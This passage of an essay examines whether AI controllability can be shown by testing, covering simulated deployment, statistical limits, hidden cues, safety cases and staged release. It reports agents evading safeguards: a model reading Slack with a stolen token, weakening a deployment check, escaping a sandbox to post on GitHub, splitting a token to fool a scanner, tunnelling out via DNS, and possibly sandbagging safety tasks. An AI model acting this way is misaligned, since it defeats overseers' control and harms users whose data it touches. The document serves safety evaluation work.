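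The copy of the code partly solves the problem of deleted records that reappear twenty steps later, since a file that the agent deletes from a real copy stays deleted. But the discriminator was a version of GPT-5.4, and the team had improved the instructions for both it and the imitating model over eight rounds. A score near 50% means that this discriminator could not reliably tell simulated runs from real ones, but another might. The team also points out that the record of the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a problem for a test of control, because if a new model breaks through a restriction that the old one stayed within, the record doesn't cover what happens next, and the imitating model may have to make it up.

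OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. It reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 by Sol (0.135%). Misbehaviour counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it. Several of the examples are clear failures of control. In one task, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without clear permission. In another, it changed a deployment script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed deployment only from the main branch of the code.

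The difference between the models is unlikely to be chance, given the total of 107 flags. The imitation was a little less convincing this time, as the discriminator chose the simulated ending in 42.6% of cases. OpenAI treats the figures as a comparison of the two models' tendencies and as evidence about risks inside the company, but not as a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the models differently.

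### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Contributors to WildChat shared their chats in return for free use of older ChatGPT models. If the method worked on public data, independent testers could make their own forecasts.

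Testing with WildChat worked fairly well for ordinary chat. In the main study's version of the test, the average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Tests with WildChat also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll found that these tests elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use.

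This approach is again weakest for agents. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and some conversations were just a greeting. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work as for the rest. These old chats therefore give an outside tester little help in judging whether an agent keeps to its limits.

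One result offers some support for a link with control. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often they misbehaved on WildChat, and compared the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings appeared in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). This may be because models that behave well in everyday use also behave well under pressure, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and the second would not support a claim about control.

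### Limits that the developers acknowledge

OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. This limit excludes many of the rare failures that most worry people who doubt testing can ever show control. The method also simulates only one reply in each conversation or, for Codex, one final stretch of work. Simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but those forecasts were about faults a grader can find in a single reply, and a model that gradually wears down a user's objections would be harder to catch.

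The graders also depend on a readable chain of thought to judge whether a model meant to mislead somebody. Williams and colleagues tested how much this matters by hiding the chain of thought from the graders on WildChat. The average error for such behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the replies themselves contain much of the evidence, at least for the models in that study.

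Checking the forecast after release would not reveal a weakness in the graders, because the same graders mark the simulated replies and the real ones. If a new model stopped writing down its reasons for deceiving people, the measured rate of deception could fall in both sets of replies, and the forecast would look accurate. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, first author of the Deployment Simulation paper, as very worried that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety tasks it doesn't like.

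Evaluation awareness seems to be less of a problem in realistic simulations than in most tests, since GPT-5.2 classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it classified real ones that way.

### How regulators credit simulated driving

Regulators of automated driving have had to decide how far manufacturers may rely on simulation. In June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries use, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers may use virtual tests, but their tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A proposed parallel global regulation calls for testing in simulation, on a track and on real roads (summarized in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A good simulation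 therefore reduces the need for other tests but doesn't replace them.

An annex to an existing UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, explains how to assess a simulation's credibility. It asks the manufacturer to:

- state what the simulation is for, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable
- record where its data came from and which version of the software produced each result
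- check the software for errors and find out which inputs affect the results most
- compare simulated results with physical tests, using measures and tolerances suited to the purpose
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin to allow for it

An outside assessor then audits the documents. The assessor may also test the whole simulation, and may ask for physical tests to be repeated if the results don't match. The amount of scrutiny depends on how much harm an error could do and how much the simulation influences the finished product.

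Deployment Simulation does well on some of these points. The team compared its forecasts with real use, traced the errors to their causes and acknowledged the method's limits. Its comparison is more demanding than a track test in one respect, because it uses what happened with actual customers. But the team's registered accuracy tests checked only whether its forecasts would beat rival forecasts, and the team did not say how large an error would be too large for a release decision.

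A safety margin would also be hard to meet. Suppose a developer wants no more than 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. To allow for the typical error factor of 1.5, it would need a forecast of 6.7 or lower. To allow for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking, it would need a forecast below about 0.5 per 100,000, or 1 in 200,000, which is the limit of what the method can measure. More realistic simulations should make a smaller margin reasonable, but someone would first have to show that they had eliminated the large errors.

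Vehicle and AI testing differ most in independent checking. A vehicle assessor can examine the manufacturer's evidence and order a track test. Outside testers of OpenAI's models have WildChat, which is least accurate for agents. But at a May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules, officials and manufacturers still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

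### Forecast rates and controllability

Even a perfect forecast of misbehaviour would not give a control failure rate, because it divides by all replies or tasks. A control failure rate divides only by those in which the system had a stated limit and an opportunity to break it. Suppose all 34 of Astra's serious flags were for breaking such limits, and only one in a hundred of the 54,218 tasks gave it the opportunity. Astra would then have failed in 34 of about 542 cases, or 6.3%, compared with 0.063% of all tasks. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but without the real one nobody can tell whether a low rate means that the agent is well controlled or that it had few opportunities to break a limit.

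The method provides some evidence on whether a system is constrainable, since the Codex graders flag agents that get round restrictions. It provides much less on the other three parts of controllability. Some recorded conversations presumably end with a user telling the agent to change course. The agent's next reply would show whether it was redirectable at that moment, but not whether it later went back to its old plan. Conflicts between a user and a higher authority must also occur in the recordings, but none of the 20 behaviours in the main study is a failure to give way to that authority.

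Interruptibility is the part of control that the method most clearly leaves untested. The annex on driver assistance uses the term *open-loop testing* for feeding a system a recorded scene that its actions can't change. Replayed chat is open-loop. The Codex version partly closes the loop, because the simulated tools respond to what the agent does, but no simulated person watches it work and orders it to stop.

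To improve on this, developers could pick out the recorded conversations in which users forbid something, correct the agent or tell it to stop, and measure how often a candidate model obeys. This would correctly count only conversations in which users tried to control the agent, and developers could check the forecast after release in the usual way. They could also insert an order to stop halfway through a simulated run, but that order would be invented, and they could check the forecast only after enough real users had tried to interrupt the agent.

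## The view that no amount of testing can show control

Some researchers would say that an agent hadn't been shown to be controllable even if it obeyed an order to stop in each of a million simulated runs. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, make this case most directly in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They think tests are good at establishing a system's minimum capabilities, and that very thorough tests could in principle assess what malicious people might do with it. But they argue that tests of behaviour can't give strong assurance about a system that acts on its own.

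### The asymmetry between success and restraint

Their argument comes down to four steps:

1. A system that completes a task once has shown that it can do it.
2. A system that fails has not shown that it can't, because better elicitation might bring success.
3. Control is a claim about everything the system will do in use, including in situations that no tester thought of.
4. Good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because the system may recognise the test.

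Nobody seriously disputes that success on a test proves a capability, although Barnett and Thiergart add that it is unclear how well a capability carries over from one setting to another. They support the claim that failure proves little with results from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. When Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. This is a strong objection to arguments that a model lacks a capability when testers have made little effort to elicit it. The objection is weaker when testers have used fine-tuning, but fine-tuning needs examples of success, and nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

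Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse. To assess what criminals could do with a model, testers need only be better than the criminals at eliciting its abilities. The testers may well be better if they have versions of the model without safety training and nobody steals the weights. A system that acts for itself is harder to assess, because it may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at eliciting them.

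The step about control is correct only if control means never failing. One escape proves that an agent can escape and that it is not perfectly controlled, but no finite number of tests proves that it will never escape. But a developer might claim only that the agent exceeds its limits in fewer than one in 1,000 opportunities, and a sample of tests can be good evidence about such a rate. Defenders of the argument can reply that some failures are so bad that even one would be too many. The acceptable rate is then extremely low, and the question becomes how many tests it would take to show that the agent meets it.

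The last step concerns honeypots, tests that give a system a chance to do harm apparently unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart write that honeypots can reveal misalignment but "never provide robust evidence of alignment". Suppose a badly controlled agent would do harm in 5% of honeypots. It would pass 100 in a row with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against that level of misbehaviour. But an agent that recognises every honeypot will pass all 100 whatever it would do in real use, so its clean record is no evidence of control. "Never" is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is right for systems that can reliably tell a test from real use, and today's models at least sometimes recognise tests.

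### Undecidability

A more ambitious version of the argument claims that control is impossible to guarantee as a matter of mathematics. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, start from the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues derive a similar result about harm:

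1. Suppose somebody has a checker that always says correctly whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the world, and then harms somebody.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops. It is therefore harmful exactly when T stops.
4. The checker would then tell us whether T stops, for any T. No procedure can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

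They also assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. It follows that nobody can compute in general whether such a machine will do harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also uses Rice's theorem in part of its argument.

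The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single checker that works for every program. It may still be possible to establish the facts about a particular program, as Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, has since illustrated. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that does the most before stopping, and no general method can identify it for every size. When they wrote, the leading candidate for the five-state size ran for 47,176,870 steps, but researchers could not rule out about 40 other candidates that seemed never to stop. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, proved that one of the two hardest never stops. The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, then settled the whole five-state case using Coq, a program that checks proofs. This is only modest encouragement, since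 a five-state machine is far simpler than a language model and the six-state case remains open.

The proof also depends on programs that might run for ever. If an agent's operator cuts it off after a fixed number of steps, it always stops, and anyone who knew its exact inputs could in principle run a copy and see what it does. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that the problem is undecidable for arbitrary models, and propose building systems that are guaranteed to halt from operations already proved safe. Even with a step limit, a large language model connected to the internet has too many possible inputs to check in practice, although checking them all would be logically possible.

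Finally, Alfonseca and colleagues require a control to stop harmful programs and allow all the others, but a real safeguard can block some harmless ones too. A firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic, for example, doesn't have to predict which messages would do harm. Alfonseca and colleagues would object, with some reason, that such caution gives up much of what people want from a powerful system, and that formal proof works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they also concede that people use their phones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. Undecidability is as much an obstacle to inspecting software or proving theorems about it as to testing, so the case against testing in particular is better made with statistics.

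### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The table uses the exact formula, which matters only for the smallest sample, and also shows what each rate would mean for a system that handles ten million tasks a day.

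| Trials without a failure | Highest rate left open (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 122 | 2.4% | about 240,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | 2.3 in a million | about 23 |

The last row has as many trials as there were conversations in the main study of Deployment Simulation, a method whose detection limit is about one in 200,000 messages. Even if none of those trials failed, there could still be up to about 23 failures a day. To bring that upper limit below one a day, a developer would need some 30 million trials without a failure. The calculation still works if one trial fails, but the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

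These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the system may never fail. For a control failure rate, n counts only the runs that gave the system an opportunity to fail. If the agent in the invented example with two networks had behaved perfectly in all eight of those runs, its failure rate could still have been as high as 31%.

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of the tasks the system will meet in use, in the same proportions. It also assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the system stays the same. If the developer retrains the model to fix a fault, the result is a new system, and strictly speaking the testers must start counting trials again from zero.

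### The experience of safety-critical software

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be ten billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

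Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix faults as they appear, measure how fast the program improves, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

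The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that confirming independence at very low failure rates requires observing the joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the complete system. Developers of AI systems can also wrongly assume independence. If a model's restraint fails once in 1,000 cases and a filter also fails once in 1,000, both fail together once in a million only if the cases that defeat one are no more likely to defeat the other, and a request disguised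 as routine maintenance might well get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what an observer with no earlier evidence should believe after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A year of perfect operation gives even odds of another perfect year, and an engineer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours. Good prior reasons for confidence, such as a record of success with the same methods, can improve these odds, but those reasons also have to come from evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same statistical approach gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed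 again. A developer whose last ten models had all proved controllable could be about 92% confident that the eleventh would be too, but only if it was similar enough to the others for the comparison to be fair.

On this view, software also doesn't allow the safety margins used elsewhere in engineering. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, so a severe test covers milder conditions. Software fails on particular combinations of events, which need not be extreme. An agent that resists an intense attempt to corrupt it might still give in to a mild but unusual request.

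These results have affected practice. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level of safety, but recognises that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

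Tests can run much faster than real use when inputs are rare. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received one input a day, and each took a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million. AI developers have an advantage because they can run many copies of a model at once, and for short conversations 30 million trials would be expensive but possible. If each trial were an hour-long agent task, 10,000 copies would need about four months to complete them all, and someone would have to judge 30 million long transcripts. A new model may well replace the old one before the testers finish.

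### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Testers can measure how close each trial came to a failure instead of counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by using the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A dangerous question that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an *elicitation probability* of 0.1%. A tester who asked it once would almost certainly record a pass, but one who measures the probability can find the weak point and study how such weak points are distributed.

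Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, among the most dangerous questions, it roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, or 10^−3, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%, or 10^−2. The exponent shrank by a third when the number of questions grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that pace, the worst question in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. The testers can predict these higher probabilities even though no question in their test produced the behaviour more than 1% of the time.

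In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 questions meant to extract instructions for making each of 19 dangerous substances. The team used a small sample of the questions to forecast the worst case in a much larger sample. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% over all settings. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time. These results are good for such a long extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of them concerned probabilities so small that the absolute error hardly mattered.

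A second experiment tested something closer to control. The team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different roles, such as a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad answer with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecasting model. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively when no role in the small sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. An agent with real tools may also behave differently from a model choosing between two written options.

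Jones and colleagues tested their method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. A system with ten million tasks a day handles 3.65 billion a year, about 2,800 times the 1.3 million conversations in the table's last row, which is beyond the range they tested but not far beyond it. A bigger problem is that they drew the small and large samples from the same source, so their results don't show what happens if users or attackers change their questions. The method also works only if the worst cases in the test are of the same kind as the worst cases in use. A failure with a completely different cause, which no test question comes close to triggering, would not affect the curve.

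### Sampling hard cases on purpose

Testers can also use importance sampling, which means testing more often in situations where they expect failures and then correcting for how rare those situations are. Suppose that one task in 100,000 gives an agent a password it shouldn't use, and that the agent uses it in 2% of such tasks. The overall failure rate is 2 in 10 million, so random testing would need five million tasks on average to find one case. If the testers instead build 1,000 tasks with passwords in them, they will see about 20 failures, and can multiply that 2% rate by one in 100,000 to get the overall rate. If they see no failures, the rule of three limits the rate in such tasks to 0.3%, and their contribution to the overall rate to 3 in 100 million. That is a much stronger assurance than 1.3 million random trials could give.

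*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) reports that importance sampling did better than random sampling in small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the idea to harmful replies. It samples from a deliberately unsafe model, which produces such replies more often, and then corrects for how likely the original model is to give them. The main difficulty is making an unsafe model that misbehaves in the same ways as the original. The method also estimates risk only for a given question, so testers still have to think of the question.

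The same limit applies to the tasks with passwords, where the calculation gives only the risk from stray passwords. It also depends on the figure of one in 100,000, which has to come from real use. Jones and colleagues note that searching harder for failures can turn up some that are too contrived to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

### Accepting some failures

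One may object that this argument holds AI to a standard that nothing meets. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability has to be explicit about what it covers. Aviation's requirement also allows some risk, at one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that this rate leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Testing can sometimes show that a system meets a modest target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

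This seems right as a reply to anyone who demands proof that a system will never fail. But whether 23 failures a day are tolerable depends on what the failures are. An operator can probably accept an agent reading 23 files that it should have left alone, but not disabling 23 companies' backups. For failures that serious, the acceptable failure rate may be far lower than any test can confirm.

Engineers who accept a failure rate also have reasons to expect the failures to be spread out. Aircraft in a fleet, for example, rarely all fail at once. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a message that misleads one may mislead thousands on the same day. An average of 23 failures a day could mean 23 every day or about 8,400 on one day of the year, and the damage might be very different.

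### A cue that is missing from the test

All three replies assume that the test contains at least some of the causes of failure. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what happens when it doesn't. He considers a model that behaves safely unless its input contains a certain cue, which is rare in the test but common in use. His example is a self-driving car tested where it almost never snows and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

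Let ε be the share of test cases that contain the cue, δ the share in real use, and L the difference that the cue makes to the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If testers draw m random cases and see only the outputs, then for any method of estimating the real risk there are models on which its average error is at least:

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

For example, suppose the cue appears in one test case in ten million and in 1% of real tasks, and the system always fails when the cue appears. In 1.3 million trials, the testers have an 88% chance of never seeing it. If they never see it, they would report a failure rate of at most 2.3 in a million, or 23 failures a day at ten million tasks a day. The true rate would be 1%, or 100,000 failures a day. By Srivastava's formula, the unavoidable average error is about 22,000 failures a day. More trials would help only if there were enough for the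 cue to appear, and no number would help if the test cases never included it.

The result is weaker for testers who can choose their own inputs. Srivastava can then guarantee only an error proportional to ε instead of δ, which in the example comes to less than one failure a day. To restore the large gap, he assumes that someone has hidden the cue with cryptography, so that no practical search can find it without the key. This shows that someone could build a model that passes every feasible test and misbehaves on command, but not that ordinary training produces such models.

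Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers the case where the cue is the test itself. If a system can detect any difference between testing and use, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that it behaves well when tested. Some systems that pass behave well everywhere and others don't, and the test results can't distinguish them. To show that the second kind is possible, he fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly announced an evaluation. It behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. He used standard training methods, but he deliberately trained the model to behave this way. He concludes that tests support a claim about behaviour under test conditions, not that they are uninformative.

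The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. If a system's behaviour outside the test may differ in any way from its behaviour inside, the test can't settle what the system does outside. The same is true of a new employee on probation, yet employers still learn something from the probation period. The important question is how likely a system is to have a cue that distinguishes the test from deployment and to act on it, and a proof that this is possible doesn't establish how likely it is.

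Testers can reduce the danger by making the test more like real use. If they replay a representative sample of real conversations, a cue in the users' messages will be about as common in the test as it was when the conversations were recorded, and the rule of three applies again. But some cues can't be part of a safe test. A system might behave well until a certain date, or until it has real control of something valuable. Testers can simulate a bank's payment system, but they can't safely give an untested agent the real one.

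Srivastava finds that testers can do better if they can examine the model's internal activity and have a probe that detects, at least imperfectly, when the model is responding to the cue. The number of samples needed still grows with the square of the precision required, so an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples. This makes the method a poor way to confirm a rate of one in a million. Part of the improvement also comes from letting testers with the probe draw samples from real use, which his analysis does not allow testers who see only outputs to do. A developer can usually collect those samples only after releasing the system.

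## The view that control must be shown by design and by monitoring after release

People who take this view treat a simulated test as one piece of evidence among several. They argue that a developer who claims an agent is under control must also show how the system's design limits it and how it behaves in real use. If some of this evidence exists only after release, the developer can plan to collect it then. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company combines test results with observations from training and internal use, controlled experiments and adversarial testing.

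People who hold this view accept most of the statistical case against relying on tests alone. But a developer who can't confirm that failures are extremely rare can still add other safeguards to catch them.

### A safety case as a tree

Other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case is structured as a tree. The claim at the top rests on narrower claims, and an argument explains why those are enough. Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test result, a design document or a record of use. A critic can therefore challenge one weak branch without disputing the whole case.

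Take the claim "this agent stays within its authorized scope", for an invented agent that maintains a company's software. It may change code and run it on test servers, but it may not touch the live service or customer records. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to say how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the company will accept lasting harm outside the scope in one of every 50,000 opportunities. Five narrower claims would support the one at the top:

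| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a simulated test can support |
|---|---|---|
| The written scope is complete, and the agent's permissions match it | Review of instructions and access rights | Little: it may expose a forgotten permission but can't show that none remains |
| The agent rarely tries to leave its scope | Simulated deployments, replayed tasks, training records | Much, if the tasks resemble real ones and the agent acts the same when it suspects a test |
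| Safeguards stop most attempts | Inspection of the design, attacks on the safeguards | Much, for the kinds of attack that testers try |
| Staff stop the remaining attempts before the harm is permanent | Drills, alert logs, response times in use | Some: it can time the alerts, but not the staff on an ordinary night |
| The system in use is still the one the testers examined | Version records, monitoring after release | Nothing |

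The three middle claims combine into one figure:

P(lasting harm | opportunity) = P(attempt | opportunity) × P(safeguards fail | attempt) × P(nobody stops it in time | safeguards fail)

If the three factors are at most 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the product is at most 1 in 50,000. By the rule of three, testing for that rate directly would take 150,000 trials without a failure. Testing the factors separately would take about 300, 150 and 30, or 480 in all. Each limit has 95% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

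That saves a great deal of testing, but only if the testers have the right trials. If the agent never tries to leave its scope, they have no attempts to test the safeguards against. They must then tell the agent to attack or carry out attacks themselves, and such attacks may be easier to spot than the agent's own. For the last factor, they need attempts that have already beaten the safeguards. Switching the safeguards off would supply plenty of attempts, but not the well-disguised ones that are most likely to fool the staff as well.

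Design can provide broader evidence than any of these trials. If no network route connects the test servers to the live service, every attempt that needs one will fail, including attempts nobody anticipated. Somebody still has to inspect the actual network, because its documentation may be wrong.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which may include cheating. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

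The technical guidelines, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them, cover three areas:

- *Alignment training.* Developers check the training data and penalise models that exploit flaws in a practice task. They track how often models recognise tests. They also hide the chain of thought from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach models to disguise their reasoning.
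- *Containment.* Developers use versions of the model still in training to attack the sandboxes and the infrastructure around them. They store the agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* Live monitors look for misaligned actions and alert a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also have a colleague who did not help write the case look for flaws in it and write a "dissent report", to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run.

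The dissent report seems especially useful, because people who want to train a model may not think hard about the branches they have left out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That is right for the tree above, because a blocked attempt supports the claim about safeguards but is evidence against the claim that the agent rarely tries. He thinks that even the complete list wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how employees or customers use the finished model.

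### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a much stricter kind of design evidence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to back a numerical safety guarantee with a proof that others can check. The proposal has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The *specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
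- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

In a simple form, the verifier has to establish that in every situation the world model allows,

P(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. For the software agent, the world model would describe the company's computers, accounts and connections, and what each command does to them. The specification might forbid any change to a customer record. A test samples some of the possible situations, while the proof covers all those in the model, so the rule of three no longer limits what the developer can claim. Undecidability is less of an obstacle too, because the developer can simply decline to use a system for which no proof turns up.

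But the proof is about the world model, which has the same fidelity problem as a simulated deployment. If the world model omits a forgotten link between two networks, the verifier can prove that the agent will never cross from one to the other, yet the real agent may still cross. A replica network without the link would mislead testers in the same way. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in September 2026. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model in training contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. If a world model had included only DNS's address lookups, a verifier could have validly proved that the AI model was isolated.

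Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model need only be accurate enough for the task and the specification. They say it should also represent what its makers don't know, so that the guarantee holds across a range of possible worlds. People can inspect the model's assumptions and challenge them. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a safe fallback when they differ.

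This is a good reply for a narrow task. In a cautious model of the network, any open service could carry any message, so the proof would fail until engineers closed the gap in DNS. The reply is less convincing for an agent that deals with people, since nobody has a mathematical model of how an employee responds to a persuasive email. The safe fallback also means that part of the assurance comes from monitoring the system in use, as it does for a system with no proof.

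### Release in stages

A developer that widens access gradually can get evidence from real use while exposing few people to risk. OpenAI reviews the risks before each step. It relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring while it trains a model, then more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as employees and then customers get access. Each stage therefore needs different evidence. A test showing that a sandbox holds is little help in judging an agent once employees have given it their Slack messages and code.

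OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a release going wrong at an early stage, when a model built to work alone for long periods did things in limited internal use that OpenAI's tests had not caught. In one run on a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after spotting an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

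Each step in a sequence like that can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. An outsider might have given a higher rating to one of these, a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

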